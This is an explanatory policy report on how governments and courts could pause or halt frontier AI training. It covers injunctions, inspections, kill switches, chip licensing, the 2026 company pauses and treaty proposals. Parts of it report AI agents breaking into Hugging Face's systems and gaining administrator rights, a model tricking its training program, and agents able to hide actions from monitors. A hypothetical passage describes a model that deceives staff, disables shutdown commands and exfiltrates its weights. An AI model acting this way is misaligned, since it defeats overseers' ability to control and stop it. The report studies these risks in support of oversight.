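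Exceeding a compute limit would be an easy offence to prove, but making it a crime could punish harmless people. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed to make a bomb, a figure based on physics. No comparable calculation shows how many FLOP make a model dangerous. Heavy fines, or prison only for people who deliberately conceal a training run, would be easier to defend than long sentences for everyone who exceeds the limit.

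### Inspections without suspicion

Regulators often inspect businesses they don't suspect of anything. In the United States, the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches limits these inspections, and three Supreme Court decisions explain most of the rules.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The court sided with him but made this kind of warrant easier to get. The city had to show reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as their age or the time since the last visit, but it didn't need evidence of a violation in his home. A companion case extended the warrant requirement to business premises. Under an AI inspection law, a judge could similarly approve a yearly visit to every data centre above a certain size.

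In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. It set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary, and the statute must limit the time, place and scope of inspections tightly enough to replace the protection of a warrant.

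*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception look much narrower. The city required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. The court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. It also noted that it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

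It is doubtful that frontier AI would count as a fifth closely regulated industry. Federal oversight of it is mostly voluntary, so a developer could argue that it never entered a closely regulated business. The government could reply that developing frontier AI is inherently dangerous, like mining or dealing in firearms, and unlike running a hotel, which the court stressed in *Patel* poses no such danger. Until judges settle the question, an inspection law would be legally safer if it required a *Camara*-type warrant or let the developer challenge the demand before complying.

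The developer could delete records while a challenge is pending. In *Patel*, the court suggested that police who reasonably suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. An AI law could require the developer to preserve its checkpoints and logs. This would protect the evidence, but the developer could continue training the system in the meantime.

### Injunctions and public nuisance

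An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant one before trial, and in an emergency can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. In federal court, an order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. In theory, this is the fastest way to pause an AI project under general law.

Applicants for a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The balance of hardship and the public interest must also favour granting it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

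This test is badly suited to unlikely catastrophes. Suppose every expert agreed that a training run had a 1% chance of killing a million people. The expected death toll would be

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,

but the harm would still be unlikely. A judge might give more weight to the size of the danger when considering the public interest, but the applicant would first have to get past the word "likely".

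State courts, which hear most of the recent cases, apply somewhat different tests. Many of these cases rely on public nuisance, the old rule against interfering with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describe four efforts to change how developers work.

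| Date in 2026 | Who went to court | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida | A temporary bar on OpenAI developing new models without outside oversight |
| 14 October | Eight other states | A bar on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | A halt to further frontier development at five companies |
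| 16 November | California | Changes to OpenAI's practices, and surrender of profits from the risky ones |

Florida's request and the eight states' demands are part of a wider lawsuit about ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's original complaint focused on harm to consumers, especially children. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the state added the Hugging Face attack and other breaches when it asked for the temporary bar. Judges might find it difficult to link a restriction on future models to complaints about what an existing chatbot tells teenagers. The eight states' demand has a further problem because there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values.

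California's case comes closer to early intervention because the state treats unsafe development and testing as the nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state cites OpenAI's own report that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. After that many incidents, future breaches are much easier to predict than a first one would have been. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that every major AI developer faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

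State law may also help California get an early order. The state's supreme court held in 1983 that if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions, and will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The financial penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, so if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, about the price of seven H100 chips. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

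The nonprofits ask for the most. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The filing is good evidence that money could not repair the damage. But most people would not call a 25% chance likely, and any one company's next model would account for only part of that risk.

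Since 2004, private plaintiffs in California have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's supreme court has allowed an organisation to count what it spent responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission as such a loss. The four groups might qualify on that basis, though the companies will probably dispute it.

Developers can also argue that courts are the wrong place for such decisions. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show they were safe. Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. Judges might well agree if they had to choose safety rules for an entire industry. A court could more easily justify ordering one company to fix proven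 failures, such as unmonitored testing.

None of these cases has moved quickly. Florida's motion was still undecided 45 days after the state filed it. California sued 128 days after OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, long enough for four training runs like the one in the example.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, sometimes before they cause harm. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is about to break the law.

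The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into AI developers in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November, it had not announced legal action against either company.

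Consumer law may not fit the inquiry's subject well. If a company promises careful testing and then leaves its tests unmonitored, the FTC can argue that it deceived its customers. That argument is harder to make about a secret model with no customers. The best precedent is probably the FTC's data security actions against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect personal information. An internal model that can break into other companies' computers endangers the same kind of information.

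Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents to take part in cybersecurity tests and the agents hack somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Infobae adds that he thinks the logs are evidence of systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That is only partly true of the July attack, because OpenAI told the agents to exploit software in a test but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Still, a rule that made developers liable for the results of their tests would remove the need to prove intent.

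### Emergency powers

American police can enter a building without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside faces imminent danger or is about to destroy evidence. This rule covers a fire or a hostage-taking, but it would be hard to apply to a training run that might produce something harmful in three weeks.

The president's emergency economic powers also have limits. The main statute, from 1977, requires an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. It could help stop a foreign customer from renting American chips, but it is poorly suited to an American company's own project. A president who closed a data centre without authority from Congress would risk losing in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 when the Supreme Court ruled that his seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War was unlawful.

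British ministers have a more suitable power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare is about to occur, existing laws may not be enough, and the need is urgent. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, which might be long enough to examine a checkpoint. But ministers would have to explain why they thought a disaster was about to occur, and they didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

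### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Each of these legal powers requires some evidence about a particular project or danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies so destructive that waiting for such evidence could be fatal.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Cities could not survive for long if anyone could do this in a kitchen.

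His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Three features of today's world create the danger. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably resolve the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

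Bostrom then considers less drastic remedies. Governments could slow dangerous research, but they can't halt all invention. They could keep a discovery secret, but somebody else would probably make it again. Restricting materials works only if the materials are scarce. Deterrence fails against people who don't care whether they are caught. Changing people's motives doesn't help much if one determined person is enough to cause the harm. He suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

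He concludes that general protection would require policing that could intercept almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Stopping some dangers would take only one of these. For example, watching citizens won't solve the problem of two states that each gain by striking first.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of its GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion a year, which was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange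 rates and under 1% only after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. The $140 is also an assumption about how far costs might fall, and no one has priced a working system.

Bostrom says the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether the surveillance would be desirable overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss these qualifications.

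Bostrom warns in the paper that the world might have only hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its use, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments might therefore have to build one in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but says the risk might be worth taking.

### What preventive policing would cost

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay on the same forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that a few could be enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause one, that would be about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. They would still need the skill and equipment, so the objection is much stronger for technologies that are hard to use than for the bomb he imagines people making in a kitchen.

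A more serious objection is that governments could abuse the system. A ruler who could watch every conversation could find opponents before they organised. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could come under the control of people who would use it against the public. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. This might restrain one corrupt agency, but not a government that controlled all the bodies.

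Surveillance would also produce a huge number of false accusations. Suppose it caught 99% of those 8,000 people and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would identify 7,920 dangerous people and about 8 million innocent ones, so about one suspect in 1,000 would be guilty. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had destroyed a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but on these figures it would have to accept about a thousand.

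Research would suffer too. In Bostrom's kitchen-bomb story, the government closes physics departments, and the excluded scientists try to guess what the secret is. AI researchers who feared an investigation might avoid studying deception or cyberattacks, even though studying them is how they learn to prevent them. Other people might become more cautious about what they read or said.

The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner raise a more basic objection in their book *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but argue that preventive coercion needs principled limits, as punishment does. People are responsible agents who can decide not to commit a crime, even after taking the first steps towards one. A state that locks them up for what they might do denies them that choice. The further the prohibited act is from the harm, the more likely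 the law is to punish somebody who would have stopped or who never meant to go ahead.

This objection is weaker against a temporary pause of a company's training run, because a pause imprisons nobody and the company can argue its case before a judge while the checkpoint stays safely in storage. The objection applies in full to a law that sends engineers to prison for exceeding a compute threshold.

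### Watching data centres instead of people

Supporters of AI monitoring can reply that they don't need anything like the freedom tag, because frontier training currently requires enormous buildings and scarce chips, which inspectors can watch. A power meter at a data centre records nothing about anyone's family, religion or politics. Bostrom suggests starting with similarly narrow measures in biotechnology, such as tracking key equipment, checking customers and protecting whistleblowers, though he warns that these measures might protect us only temporarily.

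This is a good reply as long as dangerous training needs a very large site. Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. If all of them were in groups of 100,000, there would be only about 200 sites to inspect. Most would belong to companies or governments that already deal with regulators.

The reply gets weaker as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. If authorities had to register every group of 16 chips, they could have about 1.26 million groups to register from the same stock. Inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and small businesses, most of which would have done nothing wrong. If home computers were eventually enough to build such a model, inspectors would have to visit private homes too.

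Even at a large site, how much an inspection intrudes on customers' privacy depends on what inspectors collect. Meter readings reveal little about customers, but the records of a running model can include their medical questions, legal problems and private confessions. An authority that began by checking for undeclared training might later want to read those conversations to catch criminals. A law could limit inspectors to training records and require a separate warrant for anything a customer wrote.

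The reply fails completely once the weights of a dangerous model are circulating and people can run them on equipment they already own. Authorities would then have no large site to watch and would have to look for copies on private computers. That would be much closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes, so people who fear it have their own reason to support strict security at the few sites that hold such weights today.

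## Once an alarm is raised, can training be stopped in time?

Even an authority with clear power to halt training would need time to use it. Officials have to learn of the problem, confirm it, decide what to do and issue an order, and the developer has to obey. Training continues meanwhile unless somebody can pause the run first.

### Six steps in 29 days

Suppose something alarming happens on the first day of the 29-day run at the 100,000-chip site. The developer has declared the site, so nobody has to search for it. The table compares an authority that has prepared for such an emergency with one that follows ordinary procedures. The durations are plausible assumptions, not measurements.

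| Step | Prepared authority | Ordinary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm reaches the authority | 1 day | 14 days |
| Officials verify it | 2 days | 7 days |
| They decide to stop the training | 1 day | 3 days |
| They issue an order, with a court's approval if necessary | 1 day | 7 days |
| The developer complies | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total time until the chips stop | 6 days | 32 days |
| Officials confirm that the developer has complied | 2 days | 7 days |

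The prepared authority stops the training run when it is about 21% complete. Under the ordinary procedure, the chips would stop three days after the run finishes.

The 14 days match the notification period in the EU's AI Act, and that period alone takes up half the run. California allows 15 days to report critical safety incidents. If the developer had to report within a day, the ordinary procedure would take 19 days, and the run would be about two-thirds complete when it stopped.

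Verification and the court order are the next longest delays. An authority could save another week by pausing the run while it verifies the alarm. This would stop the run on day 12, with 41% of the work done, but it would also interrupt some harmless projects. Faster compliance would save very little time, because a cooperative developer can stop within a day.

In 2026, the longest delays came before anyone outside the companies could have known about the incidents. OpenAI took about 55 days after the first warning sign to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). After a delay that long, even a six-day response is of little use. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught these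 incidents.

Human reviewers can also slow down the verification of an alarm. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing simulated tasks for reinforcement learning faster than its staff could check those flagged by its automated review. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer.

### Ways to stop the machines

Most of the technology for halting a training run at a known site exists. Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of many measures as high (no technological hurdles), medium (significant effort needed) or low (not even a working prototype). They call their paper preliminary and did not grade every method in the table separately.

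| Method | Who carries it out | Technological readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | The developer's engineers | Ungraded, but needs nothing new | The developer may refuse or may have lost control |
| Suspension by a cloud provider | The provider | Ungraded, but needs nothing new | Doesn't affect developers who own their chips |
| Controls at the data centre, such as chip kill switches | The operator or inspectors | High | Somebody needs access to the site |
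| Cutting the power | The electricity company | Ungraded | Backup generators and unclear legal authority |
| Seizing equipment | Police | Ungraded, but needs nothing new | Slow, and copies of the weights may be elsewhere |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | A licensing authority | Low | Chips already in use would not have the feature |

The simplest method is to order the developer to stop. Its engineers can stop the run within minutes, and if they save a checkpoint every ten minutes, they lose at most ten minutes of training. But a developer that wants to continue may decide that the penalty is worth paying. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over a 29-day run, the penalties would total at most $580 million, about a fifth of what the chips cost.

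A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account remotely. But many of the largest developers own some of their chips, and some cloud companies have invested in the developers they would have to cut off.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power at short notice. The paper studied sites that run models for users, but a training site would pose many of the same problems. Cutting the power might not stop training immediately either, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues think that a forced shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop".

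Seizing the equipment would take even longer. With eight chips in each server, the example site has 12,500 servers. Fifty people each removing ten servers a day would need 25 days. Police would do better to seal the building, disconnect it from the internet and secure the computers that store the weights.

### Chips that need a licence

An authority could stop a training run without entering the building if the chips needed its permission to keep working. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid "operating license". The authority could issue each chip a digitally signed license for a fixed period, and the chip would stop when the license expired unless it received a new one. To halt a training run, the authority would only have to withhold the renewal.

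The length of the permit determines how quickly this works. A 30-day permit issued just before the alarm would outlast the example run. With a seven-day permit, the chips would stop within a week, and after three and a half days on average if the alarm came at a random time. With a one-day permit, they would stop within a day, but a technical fault at the licensing authority could then shut down the AI services that hospitals and businesses use almost as quickly.

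Someone who stole the signing key could license chips for a secret project, and a government that controlled it could shut down a company it disliked. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each permit would reduce both dangers, though one uncooperative body could then block renewals for everybody.

Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they need to be made more resistant to sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the technology into all of the most advanced ones. Even then, replacing the roughly 20 million existing frontier AI chips would take years.

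### Why stopping the chips is not enough

After the chips stop, the latest checkpoint still exists and is easy to copy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. One of the 400-gigabit connections used inside data centres could move them in 40 seconds. An ordinary one-gigabit business connection would need about four and a half hours, so a developer given a day's notice of a shutdown would have plenty of time to make a copy.

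The authority therefore has to secure the weights the moment it stops the run. Deleting every checkpoint would be the safest way to prevent further training, but it would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken halt very expensive. It might be better to keep one encrypted copy that neither the developer nor the authority can open alone. Officials would still have to search for other copies, using access logs and staff interviews, and could never be certain they had found them all. Barnett and colleagues give the protection of weights a medium grade, so developers still have significant work to do before an authority could rely on it.

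A halt also has to cover more than the run that caused the alarm. If an order forbids only pre-training, the developer can move the latest checkpoint to a smaller site and begin post-training. If it forbids all training, staff can still use the unfinished model to write code or attack computer systems. An effective order would name the model and everything derived from it, and would restrict testing and internal use as well as training.

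### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

| Company | When | What stopped | What the halt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A more secure way to run code reopened fairly quickly |
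| OpenAI | Two weeks after the incident, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other kinds of training |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | September, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Less capable models |
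| Anthropic | From 23 July, over by 31 August | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Other kinds of evaluation |
| Anthropic | "Several weeks", mostly over by 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Lower-risk tasks |

The wording of the two-week pause matters because the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release. OpenAI's separate restrictions on running code and using tools were therefore at least as important as the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some small experiments even after the largest run restarted.

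The September pause was broader but shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the incident that caused it to 2 September, but Press Trust of India had earlier given the date as 20 September, which fits better with the pause being announced later that month. If the later date is right, the pause lasted no more than 11 days. OpenAI blocked internet access for frontier training before resuming it.

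In each case, the company decided for itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay the model. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if a model's abilities outgrew its controls in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic was insisting it had no need to slow down only days before OpenAI announced its August pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to worry about falling behind.

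The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop and restart frontier training without losing its models. Anthropic had done something similar in February, when it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to trick its training program. The company returned to an earlier checkpoint, changed the training tasks and continued, losing three days' work.

They are much weaker evidence that an outsider could impose a halt. OpenAI itself decided which work to stop, when it was safe to resume and what to publish. METR and Redwood Research had earlier found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

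### Has any government ordered a halt?

As of December 2026, there was no public record of any authority ordering a developer to stop a frontier training run because it was dangerous. Brazil's data protection authority issued a partly similar order in 2024, when it told Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. But that order concerned privacy, and Meta could continue training on other data.

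The nearest precedent on security grounds dates from 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

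The export controls directive to Anthropic shows that officials can act quickly and that a large American developer will obey. But both models it covered were already finished, and it restricted who could use them without stopping Anthropic from training others. A rule about foreign access would also be a clumsy way to stop a training run, because a company could continue with American staff. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so outsiders had to judge its legal basis from Anthropic's description.

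Two proposals would create a more suitable power. In November 2026, a report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would remain in force while a court reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, adds that developers' shutdown plans would have to include stopping training. The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. For the example run, that is a cut from about half of its length to 7%. All of this needs the state legislature's approval.

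The federal AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. In late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because that breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

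### A model that is already acting inside the network

A shutdown becomes much harder if a capable model is already acting inside the developer's network. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a company whose AI has made its research ten times faster and won many employees' trust with useful discoveries. The AI also proposes improvements to its own containment that the scientists overseeing it don't fully understand. Tests suggest that it can almost deceive those scientists, and the safety team fears that it will soon be able to copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

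Christiano argues that shutting such a system down is harder than it sounds. He thinks AIs could have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, as well as with drones, robots and new weapons. Hacking and persuasion matter most in the first hours. A model that controlled the company's computers could disable the shutdown command or move its weights, and a persuasive one might get managers to wait another day.

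Colgan and colleagues give four reasons a developer may fail to stop its system: it doesn't want to, it can't, the system has taken over the developer's passwords and monitoring, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. One of these failures might happen through bad luck, but a capable system trying to keep itself running would aim to cause all of them at once, by deceiving staff, sending them false readings and breaking the computers that carry the shutdown order.

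There is still a good case that an early shutdown is feasible. During pre-training, a model only predicts data and has no tools it could use to resist. After that, a large model still needs specialised hardware. The trillion-parameter model's two terabytes of weights would fill 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it would be hard to hide a copy on a laptop. Compressing the weights to a quarter of that size would cut the number of chips to seven. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system that remains inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

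Developers can also slow a model's escape. If the data centre could send out only ten megabits a second, copying the two terabytes would take more than 18 days. A limit this strict would be impractical at a site that also serves customers, but a site used only for training needs to send out very little. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Such limits help only if the model can't change them, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a shared system in July.

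OpenAI stopped those agents once it understood what was happening. This is encouraging, but the agents were trying to get good scores, not to survive. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. If he is right, OpenAI's success is weak evidence that a developer could stop a system that does both. A shutdown is therefore much more likely to succeed before a model gets tools, network access or any route to its own weights.

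### Preparing to stop

Most of the preparations experts propose are organisational, and governments could start them without waiting for new technology. Wasil and colleagues recommend an emergency unit within the US government, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the leading companies. They also want the government to decide in advance what each agency would do. Otherwise, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies could spend the first days of a 29-day training run arguing about who was in charge.

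A named official, or a deputy when that official is unavailable, should be able to order a temporary pause at any hour. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Officials should work through these questions before an emergency, because they are difficult to answer even in a committee.

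Triggers agreed in advance would speed up the decision further. For example, a law could require a 72-hour pause whenever AI agents entered an outside company's systems without permission or somebody copied the weights to an unapproved computer. Vaguer triggers, such as "a serious risk of loss of human control" in the California report, cover more dangers but leave more to argue about.

The chip time wasted by a mistaken pause would be worth only a small fraction of the price of the chips. If the example site's $3 billion worth of chips last four years, each hour of use is worth about $86,000, so a 72-hour pause would waste about $6 million. Ten mistaken pauses would waste about $62 million, or 2% of the price of the chips. These figures leave out staff, electricity and any advantage that rivals might gain, which could well be the largest loss. They also depend on pauses ending after 72 hours,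 so the law would need to make officials justify any extension to a judge.

Regular drills would show whether the plan works. The authority could send a test order without warning, time how long the site took to stop, and then ask the developer to account for every copy of the latest checkpoint. A drill can reveal problems such as an unanswered phone number or an unlisted backup, though it can't reproduce a model that resists being shut down. An hour-long drill at the example site would waste only about $86,000 of chip time. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the California panel wants large developers to show they can shut down their models in an emergency.

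The plan should also set the conditions for resuming training. Engineers and officials will be more willing to stop a run early if they know the halt has a limit and what evidence would end it. For a model that had entered outside systems, training might resume once independent testers had confirmed the repairs and monitors covered every task the model could perform.

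## What can be done if the system is being built abroad?

A government can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory. If the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example is in another country, domestic regulators and police can't inspect or enter it without that country's consent. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law allows it.

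Police can ask their foreign counterparts for help, but it may arrive too late. A review for President Barack Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil foreign requests for evidence, long enough for ten training runs like the one in the example. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and training a large model generally isn't. If the foreign government is behind the project, it will refuse to help.

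Governments have more influence over what the project buys. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to make its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind". If it catches up, the United States will lose much of this influence.

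A government could also halt its own developers and hope that other governments do the same. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates date from late 2025 and are for reaching the existing frontier, not superintelligence. Developers who are behind might take longer once the leaders stopped producing methods and models to learn from. Six months could be enough to fix a particular fault, such as unmonitored testing, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

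### A treaty between the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would have the two countries lead a coalition to stop everyone, including themselves, from building a dangerous AI system. The treaty's rules depend on how much computation a developer plans to use.

| Planned training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
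| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. Both American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either side could refuse approval. The technical body could demand checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, a power that no existing law clearly gives anyone.

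People could keep using existing AI models, including the 50 to 100 that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

Every cluster above the draft's 16-chip limit would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could visit. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, complicates the diplomacy because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

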